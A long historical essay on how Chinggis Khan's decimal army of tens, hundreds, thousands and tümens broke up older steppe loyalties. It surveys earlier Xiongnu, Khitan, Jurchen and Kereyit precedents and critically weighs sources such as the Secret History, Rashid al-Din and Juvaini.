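# Chinggis Khan's decimal army and the breaking of tribal loyalties

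## Mongolia before 1206 and how we know about it

Chinggis Khan (about 1162 to 1227), whose personal name was Temüjin, founded the Mongol Empire, which under his grandsons reached from China to the Black Sea. He started as the head of a small and often beaten following on the Mongolian plateau, where alliances grew around a successful leader and broke up when he lost or when his allies thought they deserved more. After 1203 his own alliance mostly held together, which historians usually connect with the way he organized his people. He grouped households into units of ten (*arban*), a hundred (*ja'un*), a thousand (*mingghan*) and ten thousand (*tümen*), and chose the commanders. He shared out defeated peoples, kept his officers' sons beside him in a guard, and gave greater rewards to men who had served him than to his own relatives. To judge how much of this is true, and how much it explains,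 we need to know what the plateau was like beforehand, and we rely on a handful of sources whose writers mostly either worked for his family or feared it.

### The peoples of the plateau

About 1190 nobody ruled the plateau as a whole. These are the peoples who matter most in what follows:

| People | Country | Part in Temüjin's life |
|---|---|---|
| Mongols | North-east, on the upper Onon and Kerulen rivers | His own people, split among rival lineages |
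| Tatars | East, around lakes Hulun and Buir | Poisoned his father, Yesügei (§67) |
| Kereyit | Centre, on the Tuul and Orkhon rivers | Their khan, Toghrul, was his patron until 1203 |
| Merkit | North, on the lower Selenge river | Kidnapped his wife, Börte |
| Naiman | West, towards the Altai mountains | The last large people to oppose him |
| Onggirat | South-east, towards the Khingan range | Börte's people |
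| Önggüt | South, along the Chinese frontier | Guarded that frontier for the Jin; sided with him in 1204 |

"Tribe" is a provisional term for these groups, because historians dispute whether common ancestry or only a common ruler held each one together.

The Jin state (1115–1234) lay to the south, where the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, ruled northern China. The Jin could not police the steppe, so they bought off some of its peoples and set others against each other. In 1147, according to Chinese accounts discussed by the anthropologist Kradin in *Qamuq Mongqol Ulus and Chiefdom Theory*, they bought peace from a Mongol chief with 27 fortified settlements and yearly deliveries of cattle and rice. The chief was almost certainly Temüjin's great-grandfather Qabul. The Tatars captured Qabul's successor, Ambaqai, and handed him to the Jin for execution. Around 1196 the Jin turned on the Tatars.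 Temüjin and Toghrul joined the attack, and the Jin commander gave Toghrul the title *wang*, "prince", which is why most histories call him Ong Khan (§134).

### Khans, followers and sworn brothers

Nearly every household on the plateau lived off sheep, goats, cattle, horses and camels, and moved them between seasonal pastures. Animals are easy to steal, so raids for herds were an ordinary part of life, as were raids for women and the revenge that followed. Because herds can be moved, a family that had lost faith in its lord could pack its tent and drive its animals to someone else's camp, and people do this repeatedly in the stories of Temüjin's youth.

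A khan was therefore mainly a leader in war and in the great hunts, and he kept his people through gifts and victories. Kradin argues that such a ruler had authority but no means of compulsion, since he had no officials, police or standing army to hold people who wanted to leave. When Yesügei died, Temüjin was about nine, and Yesügei's companions left the widow and her children, one of them explaining that "the deep lake has already dried up."

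The same looseness could work in Temüjin's favour. Kradin cites a story from the Persian historian Rashid al-Din about the Je'ureyit, a neighbouring Mongol group whom Temüjin treated generously. They spread word of his good character, and some of them came over to him. Their spokesman complained that they had been like a herd without a master. Kradin reads the story as depicting a typical steppe khan, generous to his own people and terrible to his enemies.

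Men from different lineages could also become *anda*, sworn brothers who exchanged gifts and promised to help each other for life. Temüjin's father, Yesügei, was Toghrul's anda, and as a young man Temüjin used this tie to seek Toghrul's protection, bringing a sable coat from his own wife's dowry (§96). Temüjin himself swore brotherhood with Jamuqa, a Mongol of another lineage. They exchanged knucklebones as children on the frozen Onon, then arrows, and as adults golden belts and horses (§§116–117). An anda bond put no duty on the partners' followers, and no one had authority over both partners to enforce it. Temüjin and Jamuqa camped together for about a year and a half, separated, and spent most of the next two decades at war. Toghrul tried to destroy Temüjin in 1203.

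### Why coalitions split

In the 1180s, after the break with Jamuqa, a group of Mongol nobles made Temüjin their khan. Three of them had better claims by birth. Altan was a son of Qutula, who had been the last khan of all the Mongols. Sacha descended from Qabul's eldest son, and Quchar was the son of Yesügei's elder brother. Years later Temüjin reminded Altan and Quchar that he had offered each of them the khanship and that both had refused (§179). Why the nobles chose a junior kinsman is unclear, but they may have wanted a war leader they could overrule.

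The oath they swore (§123) would fit that guess. They promised to ride in the vanguard, to bring him captured women and horses, and to drive the game towards him in the hunt. If they disobeyed him in battle, he could take away their families and goods, and if they broke their word in peacetime, he could drive them out into the wilderness. The oath gave Temüjin no right to choose who commanded Altan's people or to move those people elsewhere. His own staff was also tiny. Kradin counts 26 men in the list of appointments that follows (§124), among them archers, cooks, shepherds and a man in charge of moving the camp.

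Sacha broke away first. In the campaign of 1196, Temüjin waited six days for him, but he never came. Sacha's people then raided Temüjin's base camp, where they stripped the clothes from fifty of those left behind and killed ten. Temüjin hunted Sacha down and executed him (§136). Altan and Quchar stayed until the Tatar war of 1202. Before the battle, Temüjin ordered that nobody stop to plunder, because he would divide everything afterwards. The two of them plundered anyway, as did Temüjin's uncle Daritai, and Temüjin sent officers to take their booty away (§153). Soon afterwards they were in Ong Khan's camp, and so was Jamuqa.

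Any leader in Temüjin's position had the same problem, though the Mongol court told this roughly as a story about greedy relatives. His coalition consisted of separate followings, each under its own hereditary lord, and he could lose every fighting man in a lord's camp by quarreling with that lord over sheep. Jamuqa's coalition was no more stable. In 1201 an alliance that included Tatars, Merkit, Naiman and several Mongol lineages proclaimed him khan (§141). It scattered after one lost battle, and on his way home Jamuqa plundered the people who had made him khan (§144).

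Ong Khan attacked in the spring of 1203. Temüjin escaped from a hard battle, and when he counted his men on the retreat he had 2,600 according to the Mongols' own *Secret History* (§175), or 4,600 according to Rashid al-Din. He withdrew with them to Baljuna, a lake or stream whose location historians still dispute. Biographies in the *Yuan shi*, the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty, describe an oath there. Temüjin and a small band of companions drank the muddy water, and he swore to share the sweet and the bitter with them. Few of the men named in the biographies were his kinsmen, and they included Muslims and Kitans, a people who had ruled part of northern China before the Jin. The *Secret History* places him at Baljuna (§§182–183) but doesn't mention an oath, so the story may have been shaped in part by families who wanted an ancestor in it. The loss of much of his following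 is much harder to doubt, because every tradition reports it.

Ong Khan's alliance then broke up, as such alliances usually did. According to Rashid al-Din, Altan, Quchar and Jamuqa plotted against their new host that same summer and fled when he found out. By autumn Temüjin had surprised the Kereyits in their camp and defeated them.

### From 1202 to 1227

The dates that the rest of the story hangs on are these:

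- 1202: Temüjin destroys the Tatars.
- 1203: He retreats to Baljuna, then conquers the Kereyit.
- 1204: He defeats the Naiman and most of the Merkit.
- 1206: An assembly of princes and commanders (a *quriltai*) at the source of the Onon proclaims him Chinggis Khan (§202).
- 1211: He invades the Jin state.
- 1219: He marches west against the shah of Khwarazm, who ruled much of Central Asia and Iran.
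- 1227: He dies during a war against the Tangut kingdom of Xi Xia, in north-west China.

The broad outline is secure, but some details are uncertain. *The Secret History of the Mongols*, De Re Militari's review of the standard translation, warns that Mongolian, Chinese and Persian sources conflict over the campaigns between 1204 and 1219. It favors a shorter timeline for the first clashes with Khwarazm than the translator does.

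Better equipment cannot explain Temüjin's victories of 1202 to 1204. All the steppe peoples, including his Kereyit rivals, fought on the same small, hardy horses, with several remounts per man, and used much the same composite bow of wood, horn and sinew.

### The sources

Almost everything above comes from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, an account of Chinggis Khan's rise that an anonymous Mongol writer composed for the ruling house. It survives because Chinese officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) transcribed the Mongolian, syllable by syllable, into Chinese characters as a textbook for translators. Scholars cite it by its 282 numbered paragraphs, and de Rachewiltz (2015) keeps this numbering in his English translation, *The Secret History of the Mongols*.

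The closing note of the *Secret History of the Mongols* dates it to a "year of the mouse", which recurs every twelve years. Atwood (2007), in *The Date of the 'Secret History of the Mongols' Reconsidered*, reported that probably most active researchers then favoured 1228, with later additions. The obvious reading is 1240, the first mouse year after the last events in the text. Atwood argued for 1252, just after Möngke, a grandson of Chinggis Khan through his youngest son Tolui, had taken the throne from the descendants of the third son, Ögedei. In §255 Chinggis Khan foresees that Ögedei's line may prove unfit to rule, a prediction that would have suited Möngke. The part of the text on Chinggis Khan's rise also mentions the marriages of only two of his four principal sons, Tolui and Ögedei. Their wives were the two most powerful women of the 1240s, and one of them was Möngke's mother.

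Supporters of 1228 can reply that editors added such passages to an older text. Atwood's best answer is an error that no editor had a reason to insert. The *Secret History* dates a campaign against the surviving Merkit to 1205 (§§198–199), while every other source dates it to 1217, and a writer in 1228 should have remembered what happened eleven years earlier. Atwood concedes that no mouse year fits every line. Still, 1252 seems to leave the fewest discrepancies to explain.

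Both sides accept that the surviving text contains material much later than the events, which matters more for the history of the army than the exact year. In the account of the 1206 assembly, the main evidence for the new organization, Chinggis Khan makes Shigi Qutuqu, a foundling raised by his family, chief judge (§203) and gives his general Muqali the title "prince of state" (§206). Other sources date the first appointment to 1234–35 and the second to 1217 or 1218. Atwood points out that Shigi Qutuqu was a baby in 1195 or 1196, and so could hardly have been the khan's most trusted adviser ten years later. The account of the assembly is therefore at least partly a later generation's picture of the founding, with some offices and honours moved back to 1206.

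The text also portrays Tolui's family and Shigi Qutuqu favourably. It describes the Onggirat, who had become the dynasty's regular in-laws, as a people who lived by the beauty of their daughters and did not make war, which Atwood notes does not fit their earlier history. If he is right about 1252, Möngke had just purged many of his own cousins, and his court had good reason to favour stories in which relatives betray the khan and humble companions save him. That raises a suspicion about emphasis but doesn't make the desertions fiction, and the author keeps a good deal that flatters nobody, including Temüjin's killing of his half-brother (§77). Atwood finds that other sources support the sequence of events up to about 1210 better than they do the later parts, but adds that this may only be because later historians had no equally detailed account to set against it.

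Rashid al-Din, chief minister to the Mongol rulers of Iran, wrote his history in the first years of the fourteenth century. He had access to Mongol court records that are now lost, and his work is indispensable for genealogies and for the names and strengths of army units. He is sometimes more believable than the *Secret History*, as when he says that Shigi Qutuqu was the foster son of Börte rather than of Temüjin's mother. But he could also make events more respectable. In his version the Merkit send the captive Börte to Ong Khan, who guards her honour, while in the *Secret History* they give her to one of their own men. A Chinese chronicle, the *Shengwu qinzheng lu*, often agrees with him almost word for word, but both go back to the same lost Mongol history, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

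Ata-Malik Juvaini, a Persian official in Mongol service, wrote in the 1250s, when survivors of the western campaign were still alive. He is the best source for that war and a good one for what Mongol officials of his day believed their army's rules to be. His praise of Mongol obedience is also a lecture to Muslim rulers about their own troops, so he had reason to leave out the Mongols' lapses. His numbers can't be trusted. He reports, for example, that 1.3 million dead were counted at Merv alone.

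Envoys from the Song state in southern China saw the Mongols for themselves. Zhao Hong met Muqali in northern China in 1221, and Peng Daya and Xu Ting travelled to the Mongol court in the 1230s. They were assessing a dangerous neighbour, and their accounts are reliable on horses, weapons, ranks and offices. Atwood, for example, uses Zhao Hong's account to show that Muqali's title went with his post as viceroy of the conquered Chinese lands. The accounts are weak on the steppe's past. Zhao Hong wrote of an earlier Mongol "state" that had fought the Jin, but Kradin objects that Chinese diplomats had only a vague idea of events so far north. He argues that a confederation held together by consent could look like a powerful state from outside.

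John of Plano Carpini, a Franciscan friar whom Pope Innocent IV sent east in 1245, spent the summer of 1246 at the Mongol court and returned to advise Europe on resisting an invasion. His account of equipment, camp life and punishments is valuable for the 1240s, a generation after Chinggis Khan, though he is unlikely to have understated Mongol discipline because he was warning Europe about the threat. For earlier history he relied on interpreters and travellers' tales, and he repeats a story about a country where the men are shaped like dogs.

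## Decimal armies on the steppe before Chinggis Khan

By the time the quriltai of 1206 met, steppe rulers had been grouping their horsemen by tens, hundreds and thousands for about 1,400 years. Chinggis Khan probably found the system nearby. The Jin emperors to the south ran their own version, and his Kereyit patron, Toghrul, may have had something similar. To see what Chinggis Khan added, we have to know who had commanded such units before him and who had served in them.

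### The Xiongnu

The oldest description is of the Xiongnu, a herding people who dominated the plateau from the end of the third century BCE and fought the Han dynasty, which then ruled China. It comes from Sima Qian, a Chinese court historian who wrote about 100 BCE. According to his chapter on them (*匈奴列傳*, available in Chinese at the Chinese Text Project), the Xiongnu ruler, the *chanyu*, had twenty-four great chiefs. All bore the title "ten thousand horsemen", though the greater ones led ten thousand men and the lesser ones only a few thousand. Each chief appointed his own officers over thousands, hundreds and tens. Every autumn the Xiongnu gathered to count their people and animals.

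"Ten thousand" was a rank as much as a number, as it would be again under the Mongols. Sima Qian's totals don't fit his own list of Xiongnu commanders. Twenty-four chiefs with ten thousand men each would make 240,000, but he gives the chanyu more than 300,000 archers and, in one campaign, 400,000 horsemen. He interviewed eyewitnesses and could read official documents, so he is more likely to be right about the ranks than about the totals.

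The Xiongnu system left a lot of power with the chiefs. The great offices were hereditary, and each chief had his own territory. Each chief also chose the officers below him, so an ordinary rider probably depended far more on his chief than on the chanyu. An article in Education About Asia makes the related point that Xiongnu rulers had less control over their subordinate peoples than the Chinese state had over its subjects. In battle, each man kept what he took, including prisoners, who became his slaves. Sima Qian thought this made the Xiongnu quick to chase a profit and to scatter when they were losing. In 1202, Temüjin tried to curb the same habit by ordering that nobody stop to plunder.

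Sima Qian's *The Records of the Historian* also tells a famous story about loyalty. The chanyu Touman wanted a younger son to succeed him, so he sent his heir, Modun, as a hostage to the Yuezhi, a neighbouring people, and then attacked them. Modun stole a horse and escaped. Touman was impressed and gave him command of ten thousand horsemen.

Modun had whistling arrows made and ordered his men, on pain of death, to shoot at whatever his own arrow struck. He began with game and beheaded those who failed to shoot. He then shot his favourite horse, and later his favourite wife, each time executing the men who held back. When he shot the best horse of his father, the chanyu Touman, all his men shot it too, and Modun knew that they were ready. On the next hunt he aimed at Touman, and his men killed the chanyu. Modun took his father's place in 209 BCE, after killing his stepmother, his younger brother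 and the officials who would not obey him.

The story is suspiciously neat, and Sima Qian wrote it down about a century after the events, so it may be largely legend. But it describes a drill quite precisely. Modun taught his men to act on a signal before they could think about the target, and he removed anyone whose other feelings were stronger than his obedience. The men who killed Touman seem to have been the same horsemen that Touman had given his son. The drill tied them to their commander, which made them dangerous to the ruler above him. Any later khan who handed out units of ten thousand ran the same risk.

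### The Türks and the Khitan

The Türks, who ruled much of the steppe between the sixth and eighth centuries, had a word for ten thousand, *tümän*, which is the Mongols' tümen. How they organized their army is less clear. The historian Hansgerd Göckenjan noticed that the number of large units among Turkic peoples often matched the number of their tribes. Munkh-Erdene (2016), in *Political Order in Pre-Modern Eurasia*, repeats two of his examples. The Oghuz had 24 tribes and 24 units of ten thousand, and the On-Ogur had ten tribes and "ten arrows". From the numbers alone, we can't tell whether a ruler put military labels on existing peoples or created units whose descendants came to think of themselves as peoples.

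The evidence that units came before "tribes" is better for the Khitan (the Kitans of the Baljuna story). They ruled the Liao empire from 907 to 1125, which included most of eastern Mongolia for about two centuries. The Liao court listed fifty-four "imperial tribes", many of which it had created by splitting up large groups and combining fragments, and sometimes single individuals, into new ones. In one case each of the eight old Khitan tribes sent twenty households to a garrison, which grew until it counted as a tribe itself. Seven of the eighteen tribes of the dynasty's founder were mixtures of this kind. The smallest subdivision seems to have been called a "hundred", which suggests decimal units but doesn't prove that the larger ones kept to round numbers.

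Khitan emperors also kept an *ordo*, a personal camp with its own households and troops drawn from many peoples. The ordo of Emperor Muzong (951–969) included men of the Zubu, a steppe people whom the Khitan spent much of the next century and a half trying to subdue. An emperor had good reason to recruit this way, since men from elsewhere had fewer relatives among the nobles who might threaten him. The Mongols also used the word ordo for a ruler's camp. Munkh-Erdene leaves open whether they took the institution from the Khitan or both peoples inherited it from an older steppe state.

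In Mongolia, a steppe dynasty had already mixed different peoples in the same unit, a practice that historians often treat as Chinggis Khan's great innovation.

### The Jurchen

The Jurchen overthrew the Liao between 1114 and 1125 and founded the Jin state. Their system resembles the Mongol one most closely. Its basic unit was the *mouke* of 300 households, and ten mouke made a *meng'an*. The dynasty's official history dates this rule to 1114, though court compilers may have later tidied up the record of the founding years. Actual units also varied, and Fandom's *Jin dynasty (1115–1234)* gives seven to ten mouke per meng'an.

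*Meng'an* is the same word as the Mongol *mingghan*, "thousand". A *meng'an* contained three thousand households, so the name must refer to the soldiers they were supposed to supply, roughly one man from every three households. The Mongol thousand was also a group of households that owed about a thousand soldiers, and in both cases the same commander governed the families in peacetime and led their men in war.

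*Mouke* originally meant a clan or a hunting group, but its members did not have to be related. Jurchen households brought their slaves and livestock with them, and a rider went to war with an armour-bearer, usually a relative. The Jin extended the decimal system to the Khitan, Chinese and Bohai soldiers who joined them, but mostly kept these conquered peoples in separate meng'an. Da Gao, a general of the Bohai, who came from a former kingdom in Manchuria, commanded eight of these units. The Jin discharged the Chinese and Bohai units in 1140 and most of the Khitan in 1163, after a revolt.

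Because the commands were hereditary, some meng'an early on became private armies of imperial princes, who seized property and challenged the throne. The emperor Hailing (1150–1161) broke up these autonomous commands by force.

The ordinary units declined more slowly. After the conquest of northern China, about three million people, half of them Jurchen, moved south into a country of some thirty million, and the government gave the military households land. By the reign of Emperor Shizong (1161–1189), many of these households were poor. Zhou's *再論金朝中葉猛安謀克戶的貧困化* attributes this partly to the loss of the old mixed economy, which left families who had lived from several kinds of work dependent on crude farming. They also gave up the custom of working together across households, which put each household at a disadvantage against Chinese farmers, and government relief schemes made things worse.

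Shizong responded by reforming the economy, schools and the selection of officials, and he tried to preserve Jurchen customs. Xu (2001), in *金世宗時期女真民族的危機*, a study of the Jurchen under Shizong, argues that he was responding to the changing relationship between the meng'an and the state, Khitan rebellion and Mongol raids on the frontier, as well as to poverty and idleness.

The reforms did not restore the army. In *金代漢軍研究*, a thesis on the Chinese troops of the Jin, Yan (2021) recalls an old Khitan saying that Jurchen soldiers could not be beaten once they numbered ten thousand. But by the dynasty's last decades the meng'an system had collapsed, and forces under Chinese leaders were taking its place. Decimal units don't keep an army in good condition by themselves, and they did not save the Jin from the Mongols.

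Temüjin had some direct contact with the Jin system. After the Tatar campaign of 1196 he received a Jin title, *ja'ut quri*, which ranked below Toghrul's *wang* (§134). Munkh-Erdene counts it among the military titles of the period, and it may mean something like "commander of hundreds". The Jin frontier also had Khitans who knew both the Liao and the Jin armies. Matsui (2003), in *金代のキタイ系武将とその軍団*, summarizes the usual view that the Jin relied on them as border troops, that they rebelled repeatedly, and that many of them went over to the Mongols. Matsui cautions that this view rests mainly on administrative records and accounts of revolts, which would tend to make the Khitan look less reliable than they were.

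### The Kereyit

The nearest model was Toghrul's Kereyit khanate. According to May's *Jamuqa and the Education of Chinggis Khan*, Temüjin entered Toghrul's service in 1182–83 as a *nökör*, a companion who chose his own lord. He would have had twenty years to see how the Kereyit fought.

The best evidence for a Kereyit decimal army is the order of battle in the spring of 1203 (§170). Toghrul, by then Ong Khan, plans to attack Temüjin in waves. The Jirgin go first, followed by the "Tümen Tübegen", the "Olon Dongqayit" and a thousand bodyguards under Qori-Shilemün, with the main army behind them. The bodyguards appear again when Chinggis Khan recalls the battle in 1206 (§208).

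This suggests that the Kereyit regularly used a tümen and a thousand, but the evidence is uncertain. The Jirgin, Tübegen and Dongqayit were named groups within the Kereyit, so at this level the army followed existing divisions. *Olon* means "many", so *tümen* in the parallel name may also just mean "numerous". The *Secret History* mentions no Kereyit officers of tens or hundreds. Its author also wrote decades later, for readers who thought of any large army in tümens, and sometimes used the word carelessly. In the account of Börte's rescue in the 1180s, for instance, Toghrul and Jamuqa have twenty thousand men each, and ten thousand of the total come from Temüjin's people (§106). De Rachewiltz regards Temüjin's tümen as a later addition. May is more willing to believe that Temüjin had troops, but doubts that his following amounted to more than a few hundred people.

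May proposes that Temüjin learned to command from Jamuqa, who in this reading was Toghrul's war leader. In the same campaign Jamuqa set the place and time for the armies to meet, and he scolded Toghrul and Temüjin for arriving three days late (§108). May compares this with the strict timetables of later Mongol campaigns. His proposal is a reasonable guess about planning and punctuality, but the *Secret History* records no raids or campaigns during the year and a half when Temüjin and Jamuqa camped together, and it doesn't connect Jamuqa with units of ten.

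### Did Chinggis Khan inherit a state?

Munkh-Erdene argues for much greater continuity. In his account, the Liao ruled the steppe through hereditary divisions, which became independent when the empire fell in 1125, and their commanders became lords. The "tribes" of Temüjin's youth were largely what remained of these divisions, and the strongest of their rulers was the Kereyit khan, whose predecessors had held titles from the Liao court. On this view, Chinggis Khan took over a kingdom that already claimed supremacy on the plateau. He then broke up the old Liao divisions and put their people into new units, as the Liao had done with the peoples before them.

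The argument explains how the leader of a few thousand horsemen could organize a whole population into numbered units within three years, which is hard to account for if rulers had no officials or police, as Kradin describes them. If people on the plateau were used to such units, the leader needed only to rearrange them.

Part of the evidence, the use of Khitan titles, is solid. *Senggüm*, the title of Ong Khan's son, comes from a Khitan title for the administrator of a tribe. Two early Mongol nobles in §47 also bear Khitan titles: Charaqai-lingqu, where *lingqu* was a senggüm's assistant, and his son Senggüm-Bilge, the father of the khan Ambaqai. But a court could give titles to chiefs whose people it had never organized, as the Jin did in 1196. Charaqai was also not Temüjin's ancestor but belonged to a side branch, from which Temüjin's rivals the Tayichi'ut descended, so these titles don't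 make Chinggis Khan the heir of a line of Khitan commanders.

The link between the Kereyit and the Liao depends on identifying the Kereyit with the Zubu. The Khitan received the surrender of the Zubu khan in 1003 and divided his country among several military governors. A later Zubu ruler, whose name Chinese writers spelled Mo-ku-ssü, fought the Khitan until they captured him in 1100 and had him cut to pieces in a marketplace. He was probably Toghrul's grandfather Marghuz, since the names are close. Rashid al-Din says instead that the Tatars captured Marghuz and sent him to the Jurchen king, who had him nailed to a wooden donkey, but a Persian writer two centuries later could easily have confused the Khitan with the Jurchen.

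Even so, it shows only that governors once divided up the Kereyit country, not that their divisions survived the eighty years between the fall of the Liao and 1203. For most of the other peoples, even the starting point is uncertain. According to Munkh-Erdene, scholars confidently identify the Merkit and the Uriangqai among the tribes of the Liao, but are less sure about the Onggirat and the Naiman.

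The claim that the Kereyit throne was already supreme rests mainly on the *Secret History*. In it, Temüjin credits Heaven with bringing him to the "high throne" after his victory (§187), and the Naiman ruler calls Ong Khan the "great khan" of old (§189). Both phrases made Temüjin's victory look grander. Nobody has produced a text in which a Mongol or Kereyit lord before 1203 commands a named Liao division or appoints officers of tens. I think the steppe peoples of Temüjin's time probably inherited much from the Khitan in general, including the habit of ruling through numbered units, but this is unproven for any particular people.

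### The five systems compared

| People | Who commanded | Did units follow existing groups? | Hereditary posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiongnu | Twenty-four great chiefs, who appointed their own lower officers | Probably in large part; each chief had his own territory | Yes for the great offices; unclear below them |
| Türks | Unclear in detail; probably princes and tribal chiefs | Often, to judge by the matching numbers of tribes and units | Unclear |
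| Khitan | Administrators of the "tribes"; the emperor in his own ordo | Partly; the court also split groups and made mixed ones | Tended to become so |
| Jurchen | Heads of the meng'an and mouke | Partly; foreign recruits usually had separate units | Yes |
| Kereyit | The khan, with nobles over the separate divisions | Yes, at least for the large divisions | Unclear |

In 1204 Temüjin counted his men and divided them into thousands, hundreds and tens (§191), and he probably went further than earlier steppe rulers in appointing their officers himself. Xiongnu chiefs had picked their own captains, whereas in the *Secret History* Temüjin names the officers at all three levels. He could do this because by then he had killed or driven out most of the lords who would have claimed that right.

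## How the units of ten, a hundred and a thousand worked

Temüjin counted his men in the spring of 1204 on the Qalqa river in eastern Mongolia, while preparing to fight the Naiman. He also chose his first 150 guards there (§191). The *Secret History* gives no total for his men, but it was probably small, since soon afterwards every man lit five fires at night to make the army look larger to the Naiman (§193). Two years later he extended the count to nearly everyone on the plateau. At the quriltai of 1206 Chinggis Khan named commanders over 95 thousands, not including the "people of the forest" to the north (§202). He then formed tümens above the thousands (§224).

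### The thousand as a community

Like the Jurchen meng'an, the thousand was a group of households that continued to exist in peacetime. The *Yuan shi* describes the ten similarly, with its men fighting on horseback and, once dismounted, camping together and tending their animals.

A household's flock needed far more grass than its soldier's horses. John Masson Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, reckons that a household needed about 100 sheep to live decently and that a horse eats as much as five sheep, so a soldier's five riding horses ate as much as 25 sheep. A full thousand with one soldier per household needed pasture for the equivalent of 125,000 sheep, four-fifths of it for the flocks. The men therefore usually left their families in a base camp, which had its own pastures, officials and guards. Sacha's people had raided such a camp in 1196.

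The commander of a thousand could also call on the households for goods and labour. Juvaini, in *The World-Conqueror*, called the Mongols an army that was also a peasantry. They owed a levy on their herds, supplied official travellers with food and mounts, and maintained the post stations where messengers changed horses. Two tümens shared the upkeep of each station and had to replace whatever inspectors found missing each year. If a man was away at war, his wife did his share of the labour. Much of this dates from the reigns of Chinggis Khan's successors, and the demands of his own time were probably less regular.

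Atwood calls the basic unit of Mongol society "a unit of local government", a closed community that depended on the state to function. Munkh-Erdene (2018) notes in *The Rise of the Chinggisid Dynasty* that Atwood built his case on periods when everyone agrees a Mongol state existed. This is a problem for applying the model to the Mongolian plateau before 1206, but it matters less for the units of a thousand, since Atwood's evidence begins in 1225.

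### Who served, and with what

Every able-bodied man was liable to serve. *The Art of War under Chinggis Qahan (Genghis Khan)* (Onon, 2001) gives the ages as 14 to 60, while the *Yuan shi* has 15 to 70. The lower limits are probably the same, because the Chinese counted a newborn child as one year old. The men didn't all ride out at once. Carpini reported that the khan was calling up three men in every ten for the invasion of Europe planned in 1246 (*The Mongol Empire*, Oregon State University's collection of translated sources).

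Each man brought his own equipment. Carpini says that each man needed two or three bows, or at least one good one. The World History Encyclopedia also lists about sixty arrows, an axe, a lasso, a file for arrowheads, a sewing kit, a cooking pot, and a leather bag that doubled as a float at river crossings. Ten riders shared a tent. The Mongols made their own bows to fit themselves, so Smith argues that the bows varied in strength with their owners. He rejects a Song envoy's report that every bow needed a pull of at least 166 pounds.

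The unit supplied larger or shared items. Before a campaign, officers listed everything needed, from needles and ropes to donkeys and camels, and each man contributed according to his ten or hundred. At the review the men laid out their gear, and Juvaini says commanders severely punished those responsible if even a little was missing.

The horses were nearly always geldings, which were easier to manage than stallions. With five, a soldier could ride a fresh horse every day and rest each for four days. This fits Carpini's remark that a Mongol did not ride the same horse again for three or four days.

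The soldiers received booty but no regular pay. Juvaini thought this a great advantage over Muslim armies, whose commanders invented soldiers to collect their wages and had men impersonate one another at inspections. He compares these commanders to a shepherd who, when an accountant asked how many sheep remained, asked whether he meant in the register or in the flock. A Mongol commander had no such reason to exaggerate, since each extra man on his roll was another he had to equip and send. He did have some reason to hide men, which Juvaini doesn't discuss.

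### From the khan to one rider

Ninety-five units of a thousand contained 950 hundreds and 9,500 tens. If each unit had its own leader, there were 95 + 950 + 9,500 = 10,545 posts, and each holder directly commanded about ten people. It is less clear whether the leaders were among the 95,000 men or additional to them. Juvaini says that one man in each ten commanded the other nine, and that one of every ten such leaders also commanded the hundred. Simon of Saint-Quentin's *History of the Tartars*, a friar's account from the 1240s, includes a legend about the Mongols' rise in which the leaders also belong to their own groups. If these accounts are right, 9,500 men filled all 10,545 posts, because a commander of a thousand also led a hundred and a ten.

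If the khan wanted 3,000 men from one tümen, he told its commander, who asked each of his ten commanders of thousands for 300. Each of these asked his ten commanders of hundreds for thirty men apiece, and each of those asked his ten leaders of ten for three. The leader of ten camped beside his men, so he knew who was ill and whose horses were thin, and could pick the three. The order passed through four people between the khan and the rider. Marco Polo, the Venetian who lived in the empire in the later thirteenth century, saw the advantage of a system in which nobody had to give orders to more than ten people.

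This also made it easier to find out who was at fault. The leader of ten answered for his men, and the rules could mean death for the whole group. Juvaini claims that the Mongols had done away with muster rolls and the clerks who kept them. This is believable for the smaller units, where a leader could count his people by looking at them. His claim that troops arrived neither early nor late by "a twinkling of an eye" is praise and can't be taken as evidence of their punctuality.

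The khan normally reached a thousand households through one commander, so the system was vulnerable at every level to a commander who disobeyed. The khan had to replace such a man quickly. Juvaini says a single horseman was enough to carry out the punishment, even on a commander of 100,000 who was as far from the khan as sunrise is from sunset.

### Why units ran short

A unit kept its name when it lost men. Some died in battle or of disease, some households became too poor to supply a mounted soldier, and somebody had to stay with the herds. Other men left to serve in the khan's guard or in distant garrisons. A commander of a thousand might therefore have had a full thousand soldiers only on the day he was appointed.

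Smith's work on the battle of Homs in Syria in 1260 gives a rough idea of how close units were to full strength. About 6,000 Mongols fought there in eight squadrons, an average of 750 men each. Smith thinks most of the squadrons were units of a thousand, in which case a typical one was a quarter short. But many of these men had probably just survived the Mongol defeat at Ayn Jalut, so the squadrons may have been unusually depleted.

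The officials who worked with this system under Chinggis Khan's grandson Kublai, the founder of the Yuan dynasty, didn't expect a thousand to contain a thousand men. Their rules graded commanders of thousands by whether they had at least 700, 500 or 300 soldiers, and commanders of tümens by whether they had at least 7,000, 5,000 or 3,000. These rules applied to garrisons in China two generations after 1206, so they don't establish the strength of any particular unit under Chinggis Khan.

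### The wings

If all 95 commanders had been directly below the khan, he would have had far more than ten people to deal with. In the *Secret History*, Chinggis Khan gives Bo'orchu, his oldest companion, the tümen of the right, next to the Altai mountains (§205). Muqali receives the tümen of the left, next to the Khingan range (§206), and Naya'a, of the Ba'arin people, receives the centre (§220). Mongols faced south when they named directions, so the right was the west and the left was the east. The wings were therefore regions where people lived as well as positions in a line of battle. In the battle against the Naiman two years earlier, Temüjin had led the vanguard himself and given the centre to his brother Qasar (§195).

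Rashid al-Din describes a different arrangement at Chinggis Khan's death in 1227. He puts 38,000 men on the right under Bo'orchu and 62,000 on the left under Muqali, with Naya'a as Muqali's deputy and only the khan's personal thousand in the centre. The word tümen in Bo'orchu's and Muqali's appointments was thus probably a rank, since each man commanded several times the nominal ten thousand. Naya'a may have changed posts between 1206 and 1227, or the *Secret History* may have simplified the arrangement into three commands. Rashid al-Din is usually more reliable on such details.

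### How large the army was

Rashid al-Din gives a total of 129,000 men, while the *Secret History* gives 95 units of a thousand. Fan (2021), in *The Mongol Empire*, tabulates Rashid al-Din's figures as 101,000 for the central army with its commanders and 28,000 for the shares that Chinggis Khan gave to his sons and other relatives.

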